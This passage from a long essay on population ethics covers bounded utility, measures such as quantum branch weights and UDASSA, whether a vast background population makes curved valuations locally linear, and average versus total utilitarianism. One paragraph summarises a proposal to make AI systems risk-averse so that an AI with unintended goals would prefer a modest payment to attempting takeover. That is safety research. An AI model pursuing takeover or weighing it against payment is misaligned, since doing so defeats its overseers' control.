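If every place holds a flourishing life, V = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and no world can be worth more. But a life at the third place adds 1/8 however many other lives there are. The table compares this with 1 − 2^−n, a concave function of the number of lives, n, with the same upper bound.

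| Places already filled | Value added at place 3 under the weights | Value added at place 3 under the concave function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| All except 3 | 1/8 | 0 |

If someone fills the places in order, both approaches give values of 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8. An onlooker could easily mistake the weights for a concave utility function, just as they could not tell Ada from Carl by their choices among grants. Filling the places out of order reveals the difference, because under the weights, returns diminish only when the places with the most weight are filled first.

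The weights also limit which gambles are worth taking. If humanity's certain future fills places with a combined weight of 0.2, no gamble with at least an 80% chance of yielding nothing can be better. Lives elsewhere never affect this, because they add the same amount to every option. Beckstead and Thomas showed that theories that rule out long shots must sometimes let distant lives affect the choice, but their proof assumes that goods are just as valuable far away, which does not hold under a measure. Because V is a weighted sum of what happens to each person, the measure view also keeps the Pareto premise that Kosonen found to conflict with bounded functions of total welfare.

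It gives up indifference to location. Moving a person from place 3 to place 1 quadruples the value of their life without making them better off.

The ceiling also requires a limit on how much value each place can hold. If the utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, the weighted total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite again. If everyone had a million times as much utility, the total would still be infinite, so it doesn't reflect the improvement. One response is to weigh momentary experiences instead of lives and assume that a moment can contain only so much pleasure. *On infinite ethics* calls this a dodge and doubts that we know how much pleasure can fit into an experience.

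### Quantum branches

Physics already supplies one set of weights. In the many-worlds interpretation, each branch has an amplitude, and its weight is the square of the amplitude's size. If an experiment has two outcomes with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, their branches have weights 0.36 and 0.64. Physicists use these weights as the probabilities of the outcomes. When a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one, so if lives count by weight, splitting does not multiply the value of the people involved.

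Counting branches would work less well. A reader of *PSA*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that an experimenter can prepare a quantum coin with almost any bias. The coin has two outcomes whatever its bias, so counting each outcome as one world would always give even odds.

Branch weights do not solve the whole problem. If space is infinite within a branch, the branch can have an infinite total, and multiplying that total by a weight of 0.36 does not make it finite. In that case we also need weights for places within the branch.

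### UDASSA

UDASSA, a theory based on ideas from Wei Dai and others, assigns a weight to every observer in every universe. The name stands for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The theory was originally meant for working out what an observer should expect to experience. Some people also use its weights to decide how much each experience matters.

*Summary of UDASSA*, by the computer scientist Hal Finney, explains the universal distribution with an abstract computer that runs random programs. The weight of any pattern of information is the probability that the computer outputs it. A particular program of L bits has probability 2^−L, so short programs contribute the most, and a pattern's weight is roughly 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

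UDASSA applies this to observer-moments, which are single moments of someone's conscious experience. Finney suspects that the shortest programs for moments like ours have two parts, one that generates a universe with simple laws and one that finds the observer in it. An observer therefore has more weight if their universe is simple and they are easy to locate in it. Each exact copy of an observer has its own address, so two copies have about twice the weight of one.

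Such addresses can have a finite total weight even for an endless corridor of numbered rooms. Each room's address can be its number in binary, preceded by one fewer zero than the number has digits, so that the computer can tell where the address ends.

| Rooms | Length of address | Weight of each room | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/4 |
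| 4–7 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 7 bits | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The groups have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to one. (The similar corridor in *On infinite ethics* gives a room with an n-digit number a weight of 1/2^(n+1). Those weights do not sum to one, because every length from two digits upwards contributes another quarter.)

The corridor also shows how someone can have linear returns in practice even when total value has a ceiling. Rooms 524,288 to 1,048,575 all have 39-bit addresses, so they all have the same weight. To an agent who can reach only those rooms, each further flourishing life is worth as much as the last, but filling all of them would produce only about a millionth of the greatest possible value.

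### Lives per universe and lives per acre

Someone who wants a concave function to matter in a vast multiverse could also apply it to each universe separately, so that happy people in other universes don't make it closer to linear. Hubinger finds this strange, and compares it to caring about happy people per acre. It is hard to see why a boundary between universes should matter morally if a boundary between two fields does not.

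The comparison is strongest against views that set a separate ceiling on value for each universe. As with Russell's function for two regions, moving half of a population from one universe to another could then greatly raise total value without benefiting anyone. Branch weights avoid this result because they scale the value in each branch without adding diminishing returns. Averaging over space, however, does amount to valuing people per acre. If the same million people lived in a universe ten times the size, the average would fall to a tenth.

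One reply to Hubinger is that many proposed solutions to infinite ethics depend on the surroundings in some similar way, and that even UDASSA does so slightly. A program can find the only human in a universe by searching for a human, but if there are many, it also has to specify which one, so each is harder to locate.

In a simple model of how this affects value, each human has a weight of 1 from their exact location in space and time. The description "a human in this universe" has a further weight of 100, which all the humans there share equally, because picking out one of N people takes about log₂N more bits.

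| Humans in the universe | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0001 | 1,000,100 |

The value of this universe is its total welfare plus 100 times its average welfare, so UDASSA combines total utilitarianism with some average utilitarianism. Separability fails too, because a new person reduces the weight of everyone already there. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, and nobody knows the real one. Hubinger accepts there may be a small effect but doubts it is big enough to matter, because people in different places seem about as hard to specify as people in different branches. In the model, the effect is negligible in a populous universe but would matter for the first few people in an empty one.

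### Choosing a measure

The main theoretical argument for the universal distribution is that it is "dominant". Finney explains that it stays within a constant factor of any other distribution, including the versions defined by other abstract computers, which makes it a natural default for someone with no information. The universal distribution also helps with Boltzmann brains, which form briefly by chance from random particles. If the universe lasts forever, they could vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so a simple count would make them almost all that matters. UDASSA gives them very little weight because most of them are extremely hard to locate.

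But the constant factor can be enormous. If translating programs from one abstract computer to another takes 20 bits, the weights the two computers assign to the same observer can differ by a factor of about a million. When scientists use such a distribution to make predictions, enough evidence makes the choice of computer unimportant, but no observation would similarly correct a mistaken moral weight. Finney also acknowledges that the weights cannot be computed exactly, though he thinks approximations are good enough.

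*On infinite ethics* objects more strongly to what the weights imply. In the corridor, moving four happy people from rooms 4–7 to rooms 1–4 would raise the value of the world from 0.125 to about 0.78, even if nobody else existed. The method of expanding regions at least avoids this in finite worlds. If the people in the first three rooms are at welfare 1 and everyone in the infinitely many other rooms is at −1, the weights make the good lives worth 3/4 and the bad ones −1/4, so this world counts as better than an empty one. Less steep weights would require more happy people for the same result, but some finite number would always be enough.

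People could also try to change their own weight. A civilisation that built the biggest golden obelisk in the universe would be easier to locate, because a program could search for the obelisk. If many civilisations valued their own easily located moments, they might waste resources competing to build the biggest obelisk.

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, David Matolcsi responds to such cases by treating the weights as a statement of what he cares about. This lets him refuse to care more about people just because they have built an obelisk. He divides his concern among many distributions over worlds and moments, each with a fixed maximum value. Suppose one distribution covers all of space and time, with less weight on later times, and gets 2% of his concern. Filling 0.3% of that distribution with joy instead of 0.2% adds 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002, to total value.

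If Matolcsi learns that there are a hundred times as many stars as he thought, this distribution is still worth at most 2%. A given number of flourishing stars then fills a hundredth of the share it did before. He acknowledges a resemblance to average utilitarianism but does not conclude that a small, happy population is enough. Humanity would have to spread widely to fill more than a negligible share of his broader distributions.

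This makes the weights much easier to adjust, but that is also the main reason to distrust them. If someone can reduce a weight whenever it leads to an unwelcome verdict, the measure no longer gives independent support to any verdict. *PSA* makes the related objection that caring measures are unmotivated, because probabilities, or what exists, should not depend entirely on our preferences. It proposes dropping the measure and adding up everything across all possible realities, using numbers like Ord's. But such a sum needs an order, and the essay suggests that the only principled order may come from a universal computer like the one in UDASSA. That could bring back a preference for simple worlds, along with some of its problems.

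## Whether a large world makes a curved function locally straight

Carl became more willing to gamble with his grants as the number of people flourishing elsewhere grew, and so did the agent with the function N/(N+K). Hubinger argues that almost every curved valuation should have this effect, because the world is so large. If he is right, people who think extra lives count for less should still act as if value were linear in the number of lives they can affect.

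### From a vast world to a straight line

Hubinger puts the argument in terms of happy humans, but means it to cover any final good. It has five steps:

1. An agent's utility depends on the total number of happy humans. The returns probably diminish, perhaps logarithmically, but the function is increasing and differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope at every point.
2. We live in a massive multiverse. Hubinger regards the many-worlds interpretation as settled science, though any other large multiverse would do.
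3. The total number of happy humans is therefore gigantic, and hardly any of it depends on what happens in our universe.
4. So our choices can move the total along only a tiny stretch of the curve.
5. Over a tiny stretch, a differentiable function is almost a straight line. Because the function is increasing, the line slopes upwards, so the returns to happy humans here are linear.

Hubinger assumes that the total is finite. He accepts that the argument could fail if people elsewhere make matching decisions for the same reasons, and that variety may matter. He doubts that either point changes the conclusion.

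The argument does not apply to money. Distant lives don't change Ada's rising costs, so she can still be cautious with her budget.

Economists have long known a version of the last step. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) cites Kenneth Arrow's 1971 result that anyone who maximises expected utility with a differentiable function will accept a small enough share of any bet that makes money on average. Rabin adds that "small enough" can cover bets of $1,000 or more, unless the function implies absurd caution about very large sums. In Hubinger's argument the background population takes the place of wealth, so we need to know how small a choice must be before the curve looks straight.

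### How small is small enough

Let B be the background population and x the number of lives that a choice adds. The choice then adds this much utility:

U(B+x) − U(B) = U'(B)x + ½U''(B)x² + …

The first term is the straight line. Dividing the second term by the first shows that the line is wrong by a fraction of about ½x times the absolute curvature, −U''/U', at B. This works if absolute curvature is roughly constant between B and B+x. If it varies, we can add it up over the whole range:

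U'(B+x) / U'(B) = exp(−∫ A(t) dt), with t running from B to B+x

Here A(t) is the absolute curvature when the total is t. If the integral is 0.01, the last life is worth about 1% less than the first, and the straight line is accurate to within 1%. A large B makes the straight line more accurate only if it makes A small.

A large world makes a logarithmic function locally straight, because the function's absolute curvature, A, is 1/N when the total is N. Suppose B is 10^20, which Tarsney and Thomas consider a plausible number of creatures with welfare in Earth's past alone, and x is 10^10, slightly more than the number of people alive today. The relative error is then about 5 × 10^-11. The function N/(N+K) has an absolute curvature of 2/(N+K), which also shrinks as N grows, and its error is about twice as large.

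We can also express curvature as a risk premium, the number of lives an agent would give up to avoid a fair gamble. In *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, first published in 1964, Pratt (2013) shows that the premium for a small gamble is about half the variance times the absolute curvature A. The table gives exact premiums for a coin flip that adds or removes ten billion lives, with K also set at ten billion.

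| Utility function | Absolute curvature | Lives given up when B is 10^11 | Lives given up when B is 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log N | 1/N | 501 million | Half a life |
| N/(N+K) | 2/(N+K) | 909 million | One life |
| 1 − e^(−N/K) | 1/K | 4.3 billion | 4.3 billion |

All three functions are increasing and differentiable, so they satisfy Hubinger's first step, but the exponential in the last row does not become any straighter. A differentiable function looks straight if we hold B fixed and make x small enough. Hubinger instead holds x fixed and makes B larger. This yields a straight line only if absolute curvature fades as the total grows, a property economists call decreasing absolute risk aversion. They usually assume that people's attitudes to money have this property, but it is a further assumption about the agent's values.

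### Functions that stay curved

For the exponential function, adding x lives to a background of B adds

e^(−B/K)(1 − e^(−x/K))

As with Russell's exponential function, the background affects only the multiplier at the front, so the curve in x has the same shape at every B. When x equals K, the gain is always 63% of what a straight line would give. An agent with this function therefore prefers ten billion lives for certain to a larger number at any probability below 63%, whether the rest of the universe is empty or holds 10^20 people.

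Tarsney and Thomas's general method for telling the difference is to multiply the gain from a choice by a factor that grows with the background population B, then check whether the result approaches a sum over the lives affected. With a factor of B for log N, or (B+K)²/K for N/(N+K), the result approaches x, so each life counts equally. For the exponential function, multiplying by e^(B/K) leaves 1 − e^(−x/K), and no other factor would turn this into a straight line.

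The same thing happens with a theory called geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism. It multiplies the welfare of the worst-off person by β, that of the next worst-off by β², and so on, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If everyone has the same welfare, value is an exponential function of the number of people.

If people's welfare differs, the theory gives stranger results. Suppose β is 0.99 and there are already 1,200 people at welfare 100. Adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. The person at 1,000 ranks behind all 1,200 existing people, so their welfare gets almost no weight. If nobody else existed, the second option would be much better.

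Some people want an AI's attitude to a given gamble not to depend on how much it already has, and an exponential utility function has this property. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to treat resources w as having utility 1 − e^(−αw), where α sets the strength of the curve. The aim is that an AI with goals its developers did not intend would prefer a likely, modest payment to a less likely takeover. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) adopts the same function partly because trainers can then reward the right choices without knowing what the agent already has or expects to receive.

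Such a function looks nearly straight when the stakes are far below 1/α, and more curved as they grow. In Forethought's figures, α is one millionth per dollar, so 1/α is a million dollars. The AI is then roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, which makes it almost neutral to risk at those stakes. But it would choose a 51% chance of $3.94 million over a 50% chance of any sum. Both results hold at every level of wealth.

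Forethought's curve is a function of the AI's own resources, so Hubinger's argument does not apply to it directly, but the argument does limit where the curve could come from. If an AI valued some final good logarithmically across a vast multiverse, and could produce the same amount of that good with each unit of resources, its utility would be almost linear in its resources. To have Forethought's curve under those conditions, the AI would need to value the final good exponentially or value its resources for their own sake.

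### The price of staying curved

Curvature that persists however many lives are in the background has a drawback, which we can work out by applying Rabin's reasoning to lives. Suppose someone would always refuse an even chance of losing ten billion lives or gaining eleven billion, whatever the background number. The next eleven billion lives must then be worth no more to them than the last ten billion. Since the marginal value of a life never rises, a life at the top of this 21-billion range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a life at the bottom.

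The range spans 21 billion lives, and the same reasoning applies to each further 21 billion. By the time the total reaches 10^20, the value of an extra life has fallen by a factor of at least 1 followed by 197 million zeros. This holds for any concave function that implies refusing the bet each time, whether or not it is exponential.

Rabin also uses an example from the philosopher Bengt Hansson to show what such curves imply for large prizes. A person with constant absolute curvature who is indifferent between $7 for certain and an even chance of $21 or nothing would prefer the $7 to a 38% chance of any amount of money. Rabin finds this caution about money absurd, but someone who wants to rule out gambles with lives that have a small chance of success may welcome a similar result.

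In the many-worlds interpretation, Hubinger's argument is harder to escape if lives count by the weight of their branch than if each one counts in full. Suppose a choice affects only branches with a combined weight of m. Adding x lives in those branches then adds only mx to the weighted total. If m is tiny and K is still ten billion, mx is far smaller than K, and even the exponential function is almost straight over that range. For the function to stay curved, K would have to be as small as the contribution those few branches could make.

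### Kinks, thresholds and flat stretches

Hubinger's requirement that the function be differentiable excludes kinks, which are points where the slope changes suddenly. Suppose each life adds 1 to utility until the total reaches T, and each further life adds ½. If B is exactly T, losing one life lowers utility by 1, while gaining one raises it by only ½. The agent therefore refuses a fair coin flip over even a single life, and would still refuse if the stakes were smaller.

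Making the function differentiable would not remove the problem. We could round off the kink over a few thousand lives, which would give the function a definite slope everywhere but make almost no difference to a choice involving ten billion lives. But a fixed kink at T matters only if the total is close to it. With a background of 10^20 lives, it would be a remarkable coincidence for T to lie within ten billion of the actual total.

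A kink that moves with the background is harder to dismiss. Rabin thinks much of people's caution about small sums comes from loss aversion, which means that they judge changes from their current position and give losses more weight than equal gains. Someone who felt this way about lives would have a kink at the existing total, whatever it was. Their caution would not fade however large the total grew, but they would not be judging outcomes by the total alone.

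This shows how much the argument depends on putting all lives into one total. Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, make a similar point about arguments like Rabin's, which assume that people add any income to their existing wealth before evaluating it. They show that the conclusions hold for only one model of expected utility. Likewise, distant lives can't straighten Carl's curve if he values only the difference he makes, nor can lives in other universes if he applies the curve to each universe separately.

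The argument also does not apply to utility functions with a threshold. Suppose utility is 1 if the total reaches T and 0 otherwise, and T is five billion lives above B. Adding four billion lives then has an expected utility of 0, while an even chance of adding ten billion has an expected utility of ½. If T is far above anything we could reach, or the background has already passed it, every option has the same utility. The function is then perfectly straight around B but also flat, so the agent has no reason to create any lives.

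Hubinger excludes flat stretches by assuming that the function is increasing. This does not quite guarantee a positive slope, because an increasing function can level off at a single point. For example, the function N³, extended to negative totals, has zero slope at zero, and doubling a small gain from there makes it eight times as valuable. But a concave function cannot level off and then rise again, because its slope never increases. This exception therefore matters only for agents whose returns increase somewhere, not for the people with diminishing returns whom Hubinger mainly wants to persuade.

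### Straight but shallow

Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that the line slopes upwards, not how steep it is. Steepness makes no difference to choices among gambles with lives, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the ranking of the gambles unchanged. It does matter when lives are weighed against something whose value does not shrink as the world gets larger, such as keeping a promise or the agent's own interests.

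Suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of the number of flourishing lives, plus 0.001 if the agent keeps a certain promise. With ten billion lives in the background, the agent will break the promise to create slightly more than ten million new ones. With 10^20 in the background, it will break the promise only for about 10^17 new lives or more. In this larger world, the agent is almost exactly risk-neutral when gambling with ten billion lives, as a total utilitarian would be, but it would not break a minor promise in order to create ten billion flourishing people.

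Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* shows how much the slopes of linear utility functions matter. In its example, people can spend their resources on "self-sims", which only their owner values, or on "consensium", which everyone values. Their utility is linear in both goods, but each person values a unit of consensium a thousandth as much as a unit of self-sims. Without trade, they spend everything on self-sims and nothing on consensium, even though their utility is linear in it. If they agree to fund consensium together, each gets a million times as much of it as they could fund alone, so everyone considers the result a thousand times better.

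One reply is that we should set the weights by the judgments we make in the actual world. If saving a stranger clearly justifies breaking a minor promise, we can infer how steep the function is at the actual B, however large B is. But if the function is curved, the weight of a life against a promise depends on B. With a logarithm, discovering that there are a thousand times as many distant lives would make each life here count a thousandth as much against the promise. Someone who thinks the discovery should change nothing has a reason to reject the logarithm, even though its curve has no noticeable effect on choices among lives.

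Some curved functions become straight while keeping a positive slope. Tarsney and Thomas describe a version of rank discounting in which the weights fall towards a positive minimum, L, instead of zero. With a large enough background, each added life at welfare w contributes about Lw, provided it is no worse than the worst life in the background. If the first life has weight 1 and L is 0.1, a life never loses more than nine-tenths of its weight. But this function has no upper bound, so a large enough prize can still make a long shot worth taking.

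A function with a ceiling must eventually become shallow, because if its slope stayed above some positive minimum, the function would eventually exceed any limit. Suppose an agent with an exponential utility function wants an extra life in a world of 10^20 to be worth at least a millionth of what it would be worth in an empty world. K must then be at least 7 × 10^18, and over ten billion lives the curve departs from a straight line by less than one part in a billion. If the agent instead sets K at ten billion, so that the curve is obvious over that range, an extra life in the large world is worth a fraction of its empty-world value with more than four billion zeros after the decimal point. Almost any other aim would then take priority over creating extra lives.

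## What average and variable value views imply with a real background population

For average utilitarians, creating lives has diminishing returns because each new life also increases the number they divide total welfare by. They don't apply a concave function to welfare or to the number of lives, so one more unit of welfare for an existing person raises the average by the same amount however well off that person already is.

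If B lives have an average welfare of a, adding n lives at welfare w changes the average by

n(w − a) / (B + n)

The table shows the result when 100 billion lives have an average welfare of 50 and the new lives are at 70.

| New lives | Rise in average welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.20 |
| 2 billion | 0.39 |
| 10 billion | 1.8 |
| 100 billion | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 18.2 |
| 10 trillion | 19.8 |

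When n is far below B, the formula is close to n(w − a)/B, so doubling the number of lives almost doubles the good done. When n is far above B, the rise levels off at w − a, because the average can never go above 70.

The part that depends on n, n/(B+n), has the same shape as the bounded function N/(N+K). But K expresses how an agent values lives, while B is a fact about the world, so the curvature is induced by the background population. The absolute curvature is 2/(B+n), which shrinks as the background grows.

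The background can matter even for ordinary population policy. Budolfson and Spears argue that average utilitarians can have reason to want a larger future population even if everyone in it would be slightly worse off, because the average covers everyone who ever lives, and people in the future will probably be better off than people in the past were. Suppose 100 billion past people had an average welfare of 20. A future of 10 billion people at 80 brings the overall average to 25.5, while a future of 20 billion at 75 brings it to 29.2.

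### Variable value views as averages

Variable value views multiply average welfare by a function such as g(n) = Kn/(K+n), which has the same effect as a background population. Average welfare is total welfare divided by n, so

V = (total welfare / n) × Kn/(K+n) = K × total welfare / (K+n)

The K at the front doesn't affect any ranking. The rest is the average welfare the world would have if it also contained K people at welfare zero. Someone who holds this view with a K of ten billion therefore makes the same choices as an average utilitarian who believes in ten billion extra people with neutral lives. We couldn't tell from a person's choices among populations whether the curve came from their values or from their beliefs about the world.

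K hardly matters when the real background population is much larger than K. If the background contains 10^20 lives, adding ten billion imaginary ones changes the average by only one part in ten billion.

### Convergence with additive views

Suppose we can add either population X or population Y to a background of B lives with average welfare a. Let V(X) be the sum, over the lives in X, of each life's welfare minus a. This is the value of X on a critical-level view with a as the critical level. Adding X changes the average by V(X)/(B+|X|), where |X| is the number of lives in X. When B is enormous, B+|X| and B+|Y| are almost equal, so the population with the larger V raises the average more.

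Tarsney and Thomas call this ordinal convergence. They prove that if the critical-level view ranks X above Y, average utilitarianism does too once

B > (|X|V(Y) − |Y|V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y))

The threshold can be surprisingly low. In their example of ten billion people at welfare 1, average utilitarians would rather raise everyone to 2 than add any number of people at 1.5. Suppose there are also 3.5 billion lives at welfare zero that neither option affects. Raising the ten billion to 2 then brings the overall average to 1.48, while adding a trillion people at 1.5 brings it to 1.49. The ranking reverses at about 3.4 billion neutral lives, or slightly fewer if the second option adds more people.

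Tarsney and Thomas also prove cardinal convergence, which means that the two views come to agree about how much better one improvement is than another. This matters for gambles because expected value depends on the sizes of the differences between outcomes, not just their order. So if we are certain that the background population is large enough, the two views also agree about which of two gambles has the higher expected value, provided each gamble has finitely many outcomes.

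Variable value views converge with the same critical-level view, even if they apply a second curve to average welfare, as long as that curve has a positive slope everywhere. As in Hubinger's argument, a huge background population keeps the average within a tiny stretch of the curve.

However, no single threshold works for every variable value view. Tarsney and Thomas explain that such a view can approximate total utilitarianism as closely as we like up to any population size. Knowing that the background contains 10^20 lives is therefore little help unless we also know at what size the view starts to depart noticeably from total utilitarianism.

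### Views that care about inequality

Concern about inequality can also make unaffected people relevant to a choice, because how much a new life adds to inequality depends on who else exists. One view that Tarsney and Thomas consider starts with total welfare and subtracts α × (number of people) × M, where M is the average gap in welfare between two people picked at random. With a large background, this view converges with an additive view on which a life at welfare w has the value

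f(w) = w − 2αM(w) + αM

Here M is the average gap within the background, and M(w) is the average gap between w and the welfare of people in the background.

Suppose half the background population has welfare 0, half has welfare 100, and α is ¼. Raising someone from −10 to 0 then adds 15 to the value of the world, because it also narrows their gap with everyone in the background. Raising someone from 40 to 50 adds 10, because it moves them 10 closer to one half of the background and 10 further from the other. Raising someone from 100 to 110 adds only 5.

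The result is a form of prioritarianism, in which a concave function of each person's own welfare replaces the concern about gaps between people. The background population determines where that function bends. Tarsney and Thomas prove that this result holds for a wide range of inequality penalties, provided that making someone better off always improves the world and moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes it worse.

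Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism is an exception. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a smaller weight than the one before. It does not converge with any view that adds up a number for each life and counts every gain in welfare as an improvement. With a large background population, it gives absolute priority to the worse off and treats the highest welfare level in the background as the critical level.

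Tarsney and Thomas call one implication the Snobbish Conclusion. Suppose again that the discount factor β is 0.99 and 1,200 people are at welfare 100. Adding one person at 99 lowers the value of the world by about 0.99, because it moves all 1,200 down a rank. No number of additional people at welfare 1,000 can make up for this, since together they would add less than 0.57. Tarsney and Thomas say this "seems crazy".

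### How many lives are in the background

These results matter in practice only if the real background population is large compared with the populations we can affect. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, roughly ten times as many as are alive now, but animals greatly outnumber them.

Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that one in ten dies each year. Multiplying these figures gives 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. For vertebrates, most of which are fish, they assume 10^13 alive at a time over 500 million years, which gives 5 × 10^20.

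They intend these figures as lower bounds, because most wild animals die young. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* uses the same populations but assumes one death a year per living mammal and ten per living vertebrate, which raises the totals to 6.6 × 10^18 mammals and 5 × 10^22 vertebrates. Even with the smaller total, giving one individual one more unit of welfare raises the average by only about 1.5 × 10^-19. On the average view, value is then nearly linear for ordinary choices, but with a very small slope.

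The future could contain more lives than Earth's past. If ten billion people were alive at every moment for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^17 future lives. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation spread across space could support about 10^52 lives if most people were digital. No estimate of the number of past animals comes close to 10^52.

Only life beyond Earth could provide a background that large. Tarsney and Thomas note that the whole universe seems to be at least a hundred times the size of the part we could ever reach. If life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be out of reach. They are much less confident in this claim than in the estimates for Earth, because nobody has found life anywhere else.

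The background can also include people whose identities depend on our choices. Suppose every option leads to at least a billion future people at welfare 50, but who those people are differs between options. A billion lives at that level then belong to the background, because on these views only the number of people at each welfare level matters.

### How much it matters to avoid extinction

Average utilitarianism might seem to give human survival only modest importance, because a future with a trillion people can have the same average welfare as one with a quadrillion. Tarsney and Thomas test this by calculating how much welfare the current generation should give up for a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent future generations from existing. Their exchange rate is the sacrifice per person divided by the reduction in probability.

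In their example, the ten billion people alive now have a welfare of 1, and 10^17 future people would have a welfare of 2. The probability of catastrophe is one half, and the background population has an average welfare of zero. The last column below shows what share of its welfare the current generation should give up to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

| View | Lives in the background | Exchange rate | Sacrifice for a one-in-a-billion reduction |
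|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 0 | About 2 | 0.0000002% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^13 | About 4,000 | 0.0004% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^20 | About 20 million | 2% |
| Critical-level view, with critical level 0 | Any number | 20 million | 2% |

Without a background population, the future population would be so much larger than the current one that it would almost entirely determine the average. Preventing the catastrophe would therefore raise the average from about 1 to about 2, and a future ten times as large would raise it no further. If future people were going to be worse off than people are now, average utilitarians would see no benefit in their existence.

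With 10^13 lives in the background, the future population is still large enough to determine the average. The exchange rate rises because the background dilutes the effect of the current generation's sacrifice. If the catastrophe happens and everyone alive gives up one unit of welfare, the average falls by a full unit when there is no background population, but by only about a thousandth of a unit when the background is 10^13. The importance of survival then depends on the size of the background, but still hardly depends on the size of the future.

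With 10^20 lives in the background, the future population is comparatively small, so its value under averaging is roughly proportional to its size. Ten times as many future people would make survival about ten times as important, as on an additive view.

This agreement would end if the future were large enough. With Bostrom's 10^52 future lives and a background of 10^20, the exchange rate would be about 4 × 10^10 for average utilitarians, compared with 2 × 10^42 on the critical-level view. Survival would still be enormously important for average utilitarians, but how important would depend on the number of past animals rather than the number of future people.

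The result also depends on future people being better off than the background average. If the 10^20 background lives had an average welfare of 3 instead of 0, adding future people at welfare 2 would lower the average. Average utilitarians would then have to count the catastrophe as an improvement, and the exchange rate would be about minus 10 million.

### Whether small animals count for less

The estimates count a mouse as one life, just like a human. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested counting a mouse as about a fiftieth of a person. Treating all past mammals this way would reduce the background from 6.6 × 10^17 to about 10^16. Weighting animals by both lifespan and number of neurons in the cortex would reduce it to about 10^13, the middle case in the table.

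Tarsney and Thomas add that such weights conflict with the ideal of giving everyone's interests equal consideration. But someone could go further and ignore animals, which would leave about 10^11 past humans. If their average welfare was zero, the exchange rate in the example would be about 42, and if it was 1, like that of people today, the rate would be about 22. Survival would then be ten or twenty times as important as without a background, but still far less important than on an additive view.

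The argument for a nearly straight line is thus much weaker for people who think that only humans matter. Past humans are a large background population for a choice that affects a few million people, but a small one for a choice that affects all future generations.

### Whether only the future we can affect counts

Another way to shrink the background population is to average only over lives that our choices could affect, which excludes lives in the past and in distant galaxies. Philosophers call this a causal domain restriction. Whether people should have children would then not depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, and we would not need to guess how well off distant aliens are.

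Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up a central attraction of consequentialism, the idea that we have reason to make the world better. It is harder to see why someone should improve the average in one part of the world if this lowers the average overall.

The restriction can also create conflict between people who have the same values. Suppose Dora and Eli both want to maximise average welfare in the part of the world each can still affect. Dora chooses first. She can create one person at welfare 0, who will die before Eli chooses, or one at −1, who will live during Eli's time. Eli can then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

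| Dora creates | Eli creates | Average for Dora | Average for Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If Dora creates the person at 0, Eli ignores that life because it is in the past and creates one person at 6. If she creates the person at −1, Eli creates three people at 5 to dilute the bad life's effect on the average. Dora therefore creates the person at −1, since she prefers an average of 3.5 to an average of 3. Yet both she and Eli would prefer the first row.

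Dora and Eli have the same theory and the same information, so the bad result isn't due to a disagreement or a mistake. If they both maximised total welfare instead, the restriction would do no harm, because Eli would create three people at 5 whatever Dora did, and Dora would have no reason to create a bad life. The bad result comes from combining a restricted domain with a view on which other lives affect the value of new ones.

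Someone might accept this drawback, and a promise from Eli could perhaps solve the problem. But the restriction still leaves large background populations. Most choices have little effect on how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that these animals provide a background of at least 10^12 mammals or 10^14 vertebrates. Even most humans alive today may be background to a decision about how to spend a million dollars on malaria nets.

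### Whether we know the average

A large background population makes the average view nearly linear, but the background's average welfare determines which lives are worth creating. If most of the background population is small, short-lived animals, Tarsney and Thomas expect that average to be close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. Average utilitarians would then act almost like total utilitarians.

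If most background lives belong to advanced civilisations elsewhere, the average could be very high or very low. Creating someone at welfare 40 counts as a loss of 10 if the average is 50, while creating someone at −40 counts as a gain of 10 if the average is −50. Average utilitarians therefore can't tell from the background's enormous size alone whether they should want humanity to grow.

Others could also exploit this dependence. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy is an average utilitarian and everyone in Andromeda is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans could create a vast number of tiny animals with welfare close to zero and send us proof. We would then have to act like total utilitarians, even though the new animals might make the world worse by our standards. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a strong objection, because almost any agent is open to some kind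 of exploitation.

### Repugnant and sadistic additions

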